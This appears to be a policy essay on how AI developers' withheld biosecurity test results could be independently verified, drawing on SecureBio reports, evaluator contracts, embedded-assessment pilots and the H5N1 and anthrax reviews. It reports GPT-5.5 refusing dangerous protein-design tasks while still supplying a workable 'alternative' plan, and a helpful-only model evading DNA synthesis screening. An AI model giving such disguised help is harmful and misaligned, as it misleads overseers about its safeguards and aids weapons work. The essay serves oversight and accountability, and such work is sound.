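Danger alone can't explain the government's silence, because a private evaluator has since published far more about a newer model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the date the nonprofit got access (26 October), the dates of its preliminary and final findings, and the different versions it tested. It also reports that one early version, with the outer filters off, rarely refused requests on a biosecurity test, and that OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every one. Readers can see that the review changed something without seeing any test questions. The government has secrets that SecureBio doesn't, and some government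 results may reveal what it knows about real weapons programmes, but access dates and the number of versions tested would not.

### UK AISI's reports on cybersecurity and biology

UK AISI still publishes a lot, but much less of it concerns biology. As of 26 October 2026, its blog lists separate evaluations of the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as well as the joint one on Kimi K3. These include plain comparisons that an outsider can use. GPT-5.5, for example, was one of the strongest models the institute had tested, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end.

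Only two entries carry the label "Chem-Bio", and UK AISI published both on 26 October 2026. In one study, it tested whether filtering training data works as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, which anyone can download. It found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. In the other, it tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects less than people hope. Both studies are useful for designing safeguards, but neither assesses how far a particular company's model could help someone make a weapon.

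UK AISI's December 2025 survey of trends covers biology, but only for the leading models as a group. The GPT-5.5 system card has a UK AISI entry under cyber evaluations but none under biological ones. Readers looking for the institute's view of a particular model will therefore usually find one on hacking but not on biology.

There are decent reasons for the difference. A report on hacking helps defenders, who can patch their software or watch for attacks, while a hospital can do little with the news that a model has become better at virology. Naming the strongest model for biology might also steer an attacker towards it. But naming the strongest model for hacking carries the same risk, which UK AISI has accepted. A similar statement about biology, giving a model's rank and the number of long tasks it completed, would reveal no more about methods of attack than UK AISI's statements about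 GPT-5.5, which reveal none.

### The national laboratories

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories are obvious places to test models for biological risk because they employ biologists and have facilities for secret work. The best-known case is Los Alamos in New Mexico, which announced a research partnership with OpenAI in July 2024. They planned to study how well GPT-4o, using its vision and voice features, could help both novices and experts with standard laboratory tasks such as growing cells. OpenAI was to use the results in its own framework for judging risk.

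This was a promising design because it would have measured what people could do at a lab bench. US AISI called for trials of that kind a few months later. But the announcement only described the plan, and readers can't tell from OpenAI's recent system cards what came of it. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions "previous wet-lab uplift studies" without naming a laboratory or giving a result. It adds that further studies of this type might change its conclusion that the model should count as High, so outside readers would want a summary of what such studies find.

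Apart from Los Alamos, the national laboratories' role in testing is hard to trace. Ten of them belonged to the TRAINS Taskforce when US AISI founded it, and they may well be among the "U.S. Government partners" who helped test GPT-5.5, but OpenAI doesn't identify those partners. The 2026 agreements would allow work like the classified pilot that the White House asked the Energy Department for in 2024, though NIST's announcement doesn't mention the pilot. Naming the laboratory that ran a test would tell an attacker almost nothing and would let outside scientists judge whether the right people had done it.

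### How a model gets clearance for release

The US government had no general licensing system for AI models in 2026. It relied on voluntary testing and, in one case, a direct request to a company. Cybersecurity concerns prompted nearly all of this.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump announced an executive order on early government access to the most advanced models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the order's central element as a voluntary framework for examining what new models mean for cybersecurity. Later that month, before the framework existed, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026),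 the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed. About 20 partners got access, and chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving them "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI did not name the partners, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company called the arrangement temporary and, in a statement quoted by The Journal (2026), said that such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI had no legal obligation to agree, but a company with government contracts and regulators to consider may not have felt free to refuse.

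The White House completed its framework in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a way to test hacking capabilities. By 10 September, more than a month later, the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public therefore lacked both the results of the government's tests and the rules for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith", and much the same objection applies to an unpublished testing framework.

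CAISI tests models for biological risks, as the GPT-5.5 card shows, but the public accounts of the June order and the August framework are about cybersecurity, not biology. The unpublished text may also cover biology. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of US biosecurity by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), devotes part of its chapter on prevention to "critical gaps" in how the country handles the biological risks of general-purpose models.

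No published rule specifies what must happen if CAISI finds that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon. The White House could presumably ask the developer to delay the model's release, as it did with GPT-5.6, and the developer would probably agree. The public might learn of the delay from a leaked memo, and might never learn that biology was the reason.

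## The case for independent evaluators hired by developers

The fullest outside reports on the biological abilities of OpenAI's 2026 models come from SecureBio, which tests models by agreement with their developers. No government has published anything comparable on these models. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 shows why developers turn to specialists. SecureBio had access to the model for a week in April 2026, before its public release, and OpenAI included the findings in its system card two weeks later. SecureBio's staff didn't need security clearances because their questions draw on open science and laboratory experience rather than classified intelligence, and no agency had to declassify the scores.

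A specialist can also compare competing companies' models on the same private tests. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to beat every human expert on its Virology Capabilities Test, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That comparison is more credible than a company's own, because neither company chose the questions.

Only some of the work that hired evaluators do amounts to verifying withheld evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls it "confirmation" when outsiders check a developer's own tests and reasoning, "robustness" when they test the model with their own methods, and "supplementation" when they lend the developer expertise for its internal work. SecureBio's reports mostly cover robustness work. SecureBio runs its own tests on the model and doesn't judge the transcripts and results that OpenAI withholds. This testing is still valuable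 because it could show that a company's tests were too easy or that the company hadn't tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a good example of confirmation. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI adversarially retrained it to see whether an attacker could bring it up to the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Few outside organizations had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI had outside assessors review its methods and results over several weeks instead. It then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is close to what a reader would want for biology in general, although OpenAI wrote the record itself.

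The Frontier Model Forum admits that few organizations can do such work and that few people know both AI testing and a field like virology. It also advises developers to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary". That is sensible for details about pathogens, but in practice the developer decides what is necessary.

### Who tests for biology, and for whom

SecureBio works for most of the leading developers. Its executive director, Mueller, and the director of its AI work, Donoughe, list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as companies that have cited its tests in model cards or risk frameworks (*2025 in Review*, 2026). SecureBio licenses its tests to several companies, collects expert scores for comparison, checks the quality of other tests and assesses whole models before release. It has a biology research contract with CAISI and is part of another with the EU's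 AI Office. Its grants come from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and from the Frontier Model Forum, which the AI companies set up.

SecureBio also helps make models safer. It has supplied companies with training datasets and lists of dangerous topics, which they used to keep hazardous material out of the data for several leading models. This work is useful, and the people best placed to do it are probably also best placed to test the result. But SecureBio may end up evaluating models that its own advice helped shape. CAISI is also a slightly less independent second opinion than it looks, because if SecureBio's research influences the government's tests, both could overlook the same danger.

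Other firms have done narrower jobs for OpenAI. Signature Science ran the threat-design exercise on o1, and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped write one of OpenAI's private test sets.

Developers choose the evaluator in nearly all of this work, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

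### What the contracts allow

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement and may publish their work for non-commercial research, but the first excerpt requires them to submit it to OpenAI beforehand for "review and approval in writing". Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

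A right to approve a report is much stronger than a right to see a draft, because the company can hold up the report by not answering. The published excerpts set no deadline for a reply. METR (2026) disclosed that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Lawyers have an obvious reason to check for trade secrets. It is harder to see why a communications team should approve a safety finding, and METR was right to disclose the requirement.

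Another excerpt, especially important for biology, exempts non-commercial publications from confidentiality if their results come from a version of the model that OpenAI has made generally available. Results from any other version need written approval. Developers don't release helpful-only models, so an evaluator could freely publish how often the public version refuses dangerous questions, but would need OpenAI's permission to publish how well the model answers them without the refusals. The second result is better evidence about uplift. Confidentiality in that excerpt lapses after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model would be obsolete by then.

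These excerpts are illustrative, and particular contracts may be more generous. OpenAI has allowed SecureBio to publish results from a helpful-only model, so it doesn't always use its power to refuse.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's own rules

Evaluators have tried to set their own minimum terms. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist. The standard's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded and chairs the forum.

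AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information. An evaluator must be able to state that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also disclose conflicts of interest, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

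*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the wording of that last question is weak because it covers only people who "simultaneously" work for both. Somebody who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's best example is a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job while the checklist answer was "No". METR disclosed this itself, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have met the standard without doing so.

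Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address the incentive evaluators have to go easy on one model in the hope of getting access to the next. This incentive probably matters more in biology than in most fields, because there are few evaluators and the public can't examine the evidence.

SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and has published stricter rules for itself. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and states in its report if its access was too limited for a sound judgement. It charges some companies for the cost of the work and takes no money from others, and it promises to disclose in every public report whether it was paid. It also withholds some test questions from everyone, including developers, and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the shared questions to check whether the model has learned the shared ones.

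SecureBio's rules on redaction matter most for withheld evidence. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, which SecureBio then removes from the public version. But developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio also withholds hazardous biological information. It says it decides what is hazardous by using a list of prompts it thinks models should refuse, from a test called BioTIER, by consulting people from universities, civil society and government, or both.

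If SecureBio redacts anything, it must indicate whether the redactions materially affect the conclusions of its assessment. This rule is useful because readers learn whether they are missing something important, and an attacker gains nothing. For example, if SecureBio removes the name of a virus from a sentence about a failed experiment, it can say that the conclusions are unaffected. But if it removes the only result that supports a reassuring conclusion, readers learn that the conclusion rests on evidence they cannot see. The rule depends, however, on SecureBio's judgement of what is material, which readers cannot check.

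It is less clear how these rules fit with a contract like the ones OpenAI has excerpted. If SecureBio's contract gave OpenAI the same right of approval, OpenAI could block a whole report without redacting anything, and the ban on hiding unfavourable findings would help little. SecureBio could refuse to test the next model, but then the public wouldn't get its findings on that model.

SecureBio's remaining safeguard is to publish its own report or statement alongside the developer's, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Readers can check what difference this made for GPT-5.5.

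### Two accounts of GPT-5.5

SecureBio's full report on GPT-5.5 and the five-paragraph summary in OpenAI's system card match word for word in many places, so one was evidently based on the other, or both on a shared draft. Both include SecureBio's most worrying conclusion, about the help the model could give experts with planning, but they differ elsewhere.

| Point | SecureBio's report | OpenAI's summary |
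|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Above all expert scores, with a figure for each test | Above all expert scores, no figures |
| Refusals compared with earlier models | "Consistent with" models such as GPT-5.4 | "Stronger guardrails" than the previous leading model |
| Whether testers could weaken refusals | Yes, in some cases | Not mentioned |
| Refusals that still contained useful answers | Found in both kinds of agent task and in conversation | Not mentioned |
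| Who might benefit | Novices probably little, experienced people possibly more | Only the concern about experts |
| The model's errors | Misread some papers and defended the mistake | Not mentioned |
| Match with the released model | Not mentioned | Slightly different, and SecureBio planned to retest |

The second row shows the most serious discrepancy. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 steered people away from dangerous questions about as consistently as GPT-5.4 had, but OpenAI's summary presents an improvement. SecureBio's figures don't support an improvement. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on a test about high-concern human pathogens, and GPT-5.5 refused 0.1%. GPT-5.5 was also less likely to refuse the harmful prompts on BioTIER. But these figures don't show that GPT-5.5's safeguards were worse, because SecureBio tested it with the outer filters off, while GPT-5.4's BioTIER score included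 them. SecureBio drew no conclusion about how accurately the released model would refuse, and its biologists found the two models hard to compare directly because their guardrails differed.

The difference may be innocent, since OpenAI could have summarized an early draft and SecureBio could have changed its mind before publishing. Neither document shows which text came first. Either way, a reader who saw only the system card would have had a more favourable view of the safeguards than SecureBio was willing to publish.

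The omission about refusals is nearly as important. OpenAI's summary retains the statement that GPT-5.5 consistently recognized high-risk prompts and refused in-depth practical help, but it doesn't mention that some refusals came with part of the answer. On one set of nine protein-design tasks, the model declined the planning task in every run and still scored points, because it offered an "alternative" plan that met many of the original criteria. SecureBio saw the same behavior in other tests and in conversation. The outer filters in the released product might have caught those answers, but SecureBio didn't test that.

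SecureBio reported this finding in a way that sets a good example for handling hazardous evidence. It quoted one of the refusals but replaced the dangerous purpose and the correct answers with labels in square brackets. Readers can see that the model declined and then helped anyway, without learning anything about protein design.

Every difference in the table about the strength of the safeguards favours OpenAI. But OpenAI also left out some mildly reassuring evidence, the model's mistakes with scientific papers, and added a useful caution that the tested versions differed slightly from the released one.

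The full report also states how much testing it is based on. Three PhD biologists with 36 years of laboratory experience between them spent about 22 hours talking to the model. In one exercise, an expert gave it a set of samples and a research aim, and the experiments it proposed largely matched those in a real unpublished study. That is stronger evidence of scientific judgement than a quiz score, because the model is unlikely to have seen the answer. Twenty-two hours is short for a question this serious, but readers can take that into account because SecureBio gave the figure.

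The GPT-5.5 report doesn't state who paid for the work or whether OpenAI asked for redactions. Under the rules SecureBio now publishes, it should disclose the funding and state whether any redactions affect the conclusions. The current version of those rules is newer than the report, since it cites the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment as the most recent example.

### What the GPT-5.6 Sol report added

OpenAI gave SecureBio better access to its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to a limited group of organizations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5 with the outer filters off, but the model could still refuse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also had a helpful-only version, which OpenAI calls "railfree".

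In a test of whether a model can get DNA designs past the screening that commercial suppliers use, the version intended for release refused outright. The helpful-only version got the highest score of any model so far, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It reliably found an approach that worked against one commercial screening system, though SecureBio judged that the approach would be inconvenient for a malicious person to use.

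SecureBio published this result in general terms, giving the score, the comparison and its view of how practical the approach was. OpenAI evidently let SecureBio report on a model the public will never use. This is the best evidence that the approval clause hasn't stopped evaluators from publishing uncomfortable results, at least in this case.

The new report also gave more detail about what the model could do for people. On a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of around 59% for GPT-5.5, but SecureBio's earlier report gave it 53%, so SecureBio had probably retested it or changed the settings. In a new exercise, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. On average, its versions recovered 82% of the original tools' performance.

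SecureBio's scientists found that the model gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, but that the work still needed human input because the model lacked judgement and perspective. This finding addresses uplift more directly than anything in the GPT-5.5 report, although it rests on the opinion of a few specialists. It is harder to determine what any of these scores prove about real weapons.

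SecureBio also tested the safeguards after the limited release began. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts. SecureBio included the refusal rate, which is unfavourable to OpenAI, in a summary for general readers that also thanked the company's safety team.

### Findings known only in the developer's words

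SecureBio's reports are useful partly because readers can compare them with OpenAI's summaries. For much of the other outside work on biology, the public has only the developer's account.

The test set that Gryphon Scientific helped to write is one example. Its questions cover all five stages into which OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon, and they concentrate on knowledge that people normally get from experience or from knowing the right scientists. OpenAI has good reason to withhold the questions, but the public also depends on OpenAI for the expert score of 80% and for its account of how models compare with it. In the system card, OpenAI takes care to include one set of scores that counts every refusal as a success, so that refusals can't hide an ability. If Gryphon stated that the questions still covered the hardest steps and that 80% was a fair mark for an expert, readers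 would have an assurance that OpenAI can't credibly give them itself.

The same applies to Signature Science's exercise on o1. The finding that o1 gave no significant uplift in designing new threats appears in OpenAI's system card, in OpenAI's words. That may be what Signature Science concluded, but if OpenAI had changed "consistent with" to "stronger" there too, nobody outside the two organizations could have noticed.

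OpenAI has also used panels of individual experts. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, specialists took a helpful-only model through their own biological scenarios from beginning to end, and scored how much it would help someone like themselves and a novice. This may be the most relevant evidence about uplift that an outsider can produce in a few days. OpenAI summarized the results in its system cards, and a scientist who disagreed with the summary would have had to challenge the company alone, probably under a confidentiality agreement.

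Much of this work is what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. A company that hires a biosecurity firm to write better questions has improved its own testing, and it has no obligation to have the firm speak publicly about the results. Problems arise when a developer presents the work as outside confirmation. A reader of a system card can usually tell that an outside firm took part, but not whether the firm would endorse what the card says about it.

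### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing usually comes late in a model's development. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, objected in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo was thinking mainly of AI that escapes human control, but its argument also applies to the gap in Anthropic's biological filters. SecureBio could have tested every Claude model during those eleven months without finding out that contractors were using them unfiltered, while an evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal systems might have discovered this.

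In September 2026 the leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Later that month more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how to make such arrangements credible. They asked for the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and a direct line to the board. They would allow only time-limited redactions for specific reasons, such as public safety, individual privacy and critical intellectual property. The public safety exception would cover most information about hazardous biology.

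Anthropic acted first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them, which is a clear improvement on a right of approval. But METR isn't a biology organization. Its November assessment of Anthropic and its earlier review of Anthropic's risk report were both about how far AI is speeding up AI research.

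On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four embedded assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The terms of these arrangements vary. Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

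Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more restrictive arrangement. Transluce has six weeks for the assessment and takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request the redaction of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a much broader category than the open letter would allow. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, so a redaction can't hide a problem from everyone in authority. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

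NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the whole programme fell far short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, but was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners and voluntarily given them access.

None of the four assessments includes biology in its scope. They cover whether models behave as intended, whether monitoring would catch them if they didn't, and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. SecureBio isn't among the assessors. Under the announced plans, no outside biologist will read OpenAI's red-teaming transcripts or check the grading of its private biology tests, which would be needed for verification rather than just a second measurement.

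Extending the programme to biology would require different publication terms as well as a biologist. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction probably matters little in a study of how released models behave, but it would cover helpful-only models, which are internal. A biologist working under Transluce's terms could examine OpenAI's most important evidence and then publish less about it than SecureBio already has from outside.

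## The case for national academies and expert scientific boards

A scientific academy could supply the biologists whom OpenAI's embedded assessments lack. Academies draw on working scientists, most of whom don't earn their living testing AI models and so have less to lose if a company dislikes their findings and never invites them back. An academy can also bring together different kinds of experts. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 rests partly on 22 hours of conversation by three biologists. Ideally, a group judging whether withheld transcripts support a company's conclusion would include virologists, statisticians, people who know how to get the best out of a model, and people who know why past weapons programmes failed. Few testing firms employ all of them, but an academy can recruit them for a few months.

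The best-known candidate is the US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that Congress established in 1863 to advise the country on science. It and its sister academies of engineering and medicine appoint hundreds of volunteer committees a year. Their *Composition and Balance, Conflict of Interest, and Independence* policies cover who sits on each committee, including members' independence from the study's sponsor.

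### How an Academies study works

A study usually has a sponsor, often a government agency, that pays to have a question answered. According to the National Academies' description of the process, staff and the sponsor agree on a "statement of task", a schedule and a cost, which a committee of the governing board must approve. The sponsor therefore helps define the question, though it can't edit the answer. The study committee is bound by the statement of task, and under the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, reviewers later check that the report covers the whole task "without exceeding it".

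The Academies then choose the committee. The *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* bar a federal agency from using a committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled the committee. The Academies must publish the members' names and short biographies and let the public comment on them. They must also make their "best efforts" to keep out anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, or disclose the conflict promptly, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Public Disclosure Requirements Applicable to the National Academy of Science* (1997).

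These rules have not always worked. POGO (2021), a US watchdog group, objected to a 14-member committee on which two members had disclosed conflicts and seven more had undisclosed ties. The Academies had begun printing disclosures in their reports four years earlier, a change described in The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. A committee on AI would face the same problem, because many of the people who know the models best have worked for AI companies, advised them or taken their money.

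Before a report is published, outside experts critique the draft without the committee knowing who they are. The sponsor can't see the report until this review is over. The finished report names the reviewers, but they don't endorse its conclusions or see the final text. Withheld evidence would make this review harder, because reviewers who read only the draft could check its logic but not whether it described the evidence fairly. If they also read the evidence, more people would know the dangerous details.

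According to PolicyRisk's summary of the rules, *Title 5, §1014*, a National Academies committee may close a meeting and publish a redacted report when the material falls under the exemptions in the US freedom of information law, which cover classified information and trade secrets. The Academies must still summarize what happened in closed meetings that gathered no data. These rules therefore wouldn't prevent a committee from reading a developer's red-teaming transcripts if the developer agreed to share them.

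### The 2025 study of AI in the life sciences

The National Academies have already studied AI and biological weapons once. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for the study, and the Defense Department commissioned it. The committee had twelve members, mostly from universities and research institutes, with others from Microsoft and biotechnology companies such as Ginkgo Bioworks. Its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, came out in March 2025.

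The committee had to assess AI tools trained on biological data, such as programs that predict protein shapes. It had to consider whether these tools could help someone design an agent capable of causing an epidemic, and how they could help prevent or treat one. The study did not cover general-purpose chatbots, and the report lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples. Those are the models whose biological test results developers withhold, so the study hardly addressed the evidence in dispute.

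The committee reached three main conclusions about the tools it did cover, according to the National Academies' summary. Existing tools could design or redesign toxins, though the harm would probably be local. They might be able to predict particular features related to how severe a disease a known pathogen causes, but scarce data and complex biology limited them. No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. Someone would still have to make the agent in a laboratory, which AI design tools did not necessarily make easier.

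These judgements were about the tools of early 2025, and the committee expected them to go out of date. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the Defense Department and US AISI would decide in advance which new datasets or abilities should prompt a fresh assessment. This resembles the capability thresholds that developers set for themselves, except that the government would do the monitoring.

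The committee apparently saw no unpublished evidence from developers. It reviewed the scientific literature and heard from experts at meetings between August and October 2024. Speakers at the first information-gathering meeting included John Jumper of Google DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The committee held some closed sessions, so a speaker may have shared something unpublished, but its description of its methods doesn't mention any confidential test results. It also did not use classified information, and said the report was not meant to be a threat assessment. The study was a good review of public science by a well-qualified group, but it did not verify anything that a company or government had withheld.

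### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US government board, has done something much closer to verification. It advises on biological research that someone could misuse. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) manages the board, whose members come from biology, medicine, law and national security. In October 2011, eight members received two unpublished papers by courier, with instructions to destroy the papers after review. One was by Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin. Both described versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people.

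The whole board was soon involved. Its members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls, according to *Scientific American*'s *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published by *Nature*. On 21 November, less than six weeks after the papers arrived, the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended such a restriction before. The decision was unanimous, according to a 2012 blog post about *ScienceInsider*'s coverage.

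The public heard a month later. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) gave the main finding, that the virus had more potential to become transmissible among mammals than scientists had thought. It said that the board wanted to remove details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and that the board's advice was not binding. It didn't give the vote or much of the board's reasoning, though the board published an explanation in *Science* at the end of January. The statement was fairly good for a first announcement, because readers learned what the scientists had found and what sort of information was missing, while an attacker learned little that Fouchier had not already told a conference in September.

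The plan to share the details privately then collapsed. Officials could not find a quick way to do it under export controls and freedom of information laws, and some countries affected by bird flu saw redaction as a refusal to share. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting made up mostly of academic flu researchers recommended full publication. The authors also revised their papers and explained that the altered viruses didn't necessarily kill the ferrets, which had not been clear to everyone.

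NIH asked the board to reconsider. At a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March, which included a classified briefing, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board's report on the meeting, gives both sides of the split vote. The majority thought the data were "not immediately enabling", meaning that they would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority, a third of those voting, thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling", because his viruses did appear to be both. They also doubted that the data would be of much immediate use to the people watching for outbreaks.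 Both groups had read the same manuscript. A reader who saw only the recommendation might have assumed that the experts had agreed the paper was safe. The board reported the disagreement without printing the methods.

The count is less informative than it looks. By the time they voted, members understood that redaction was no longer realistic, so they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Paul Keim, the acting chair, said that even the twelve who voted in favour were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was. Some of them might well have voted for redaction again if they could have. An attestation should therefore record the reviewers' options as well as their votes.

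Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who voted with the minority, made a more serious complaint in a letter that soon leaked. NIH had chosen the agenda and the speakers, and he believed it had designed the meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred". He wrote that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and would be affected by the decision. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reported the letter and disclosed that Osterholm directed the University of Minnesota centre that publishes CIDRAP News. NIH rejected the charge. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who also voted against publication, complained that he had too little time to assess new data presented at the meeting.

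NIH had paid for the flu research and also funded some of the board's scientists. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, favoured publishing both papers and said he followed his conscience. But when asked whether members might fear offending their funder, he replied, "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind." Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH funds infectious disease research, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Even if he was right, the worry can affect a vote. Imperiale later co-chaired the Academies' 2025 study of AI.

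Osterholm's angry letter also showed that a single member could undo some of the board's caution about what it published. The board's report had advised against adding certain further information to Fouchier's paper, without identifying it. The letter revealed that Fouchier had told the board about a further result, and CIDRAP News pointed out in *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) that this sounded like the same information.

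### The anthrax review

In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist who had killed himself that July. Many experts doubted the scientific evidence against him, so the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to review it and paid for the study. The FBI chose the outside reviewer for its own disputed evidence, much as an AI developer would if it commissioned a review of its evidence.

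The committee could judge only whether the FBI's scientific methods were reliable and whether its scientific conclusions followed, not how much weight the science should carry in the case as a whole or whether Ivins was guilty. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) describes the difficulty of using the roughly 9,000 pages the committee received. The FBI had redacted parts of some documents and often gave the same set of samples different code numbers. The files came with no written explanation, so the committee spent a good deal of time working out what it had been given. The FBI always responded to questions, but some answers were terse, and it declined to answer others on the grounds that they concerned the criminal investigation, although the committee explained that they were about science.

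In November 2010, when the report was nearly finished, the FBI said it had more evidence to show the committee, and in December it delivered another 641 pages. The committee had made "repeated requests" for all relevant material, according to *Opening Statement* by its leaders, Gast and Relman. (David Relman would vote on the flu papers a year later.) Rush Holt, a congressman and physicist, suspected an attempt to "steer or otherwise pressure" the committee, according to a press report reposted by Jarvik (2010) in *FBI Delays NAS Anthrax Report*. The new pages did not change the main finding, but they contained information about samples from a suspected terrorist site overseas, which led the committee to add a finding and a recommendation.

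The committee also learned in November that there was relevant classified material. It decided not to examine this material because time was short and its agreement with the FBI was that everything it considered would become public. It recommended that someone else review the classified files. The FBI had relied during the investigation on a group of agency directors and leading scientists with top secret clearances, and the committee didn't see that group's materials either.

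The agreement served openness well, since about 9,600 pages went into a public file when the report came out. The same terms would make it impossible to review an AI company's evidence, because the developer could not hand over a transcript that the committee would later have to release. A committee on AI and biology would need different terms, or would have to leave the most sensitive files to overseers with security clearances.

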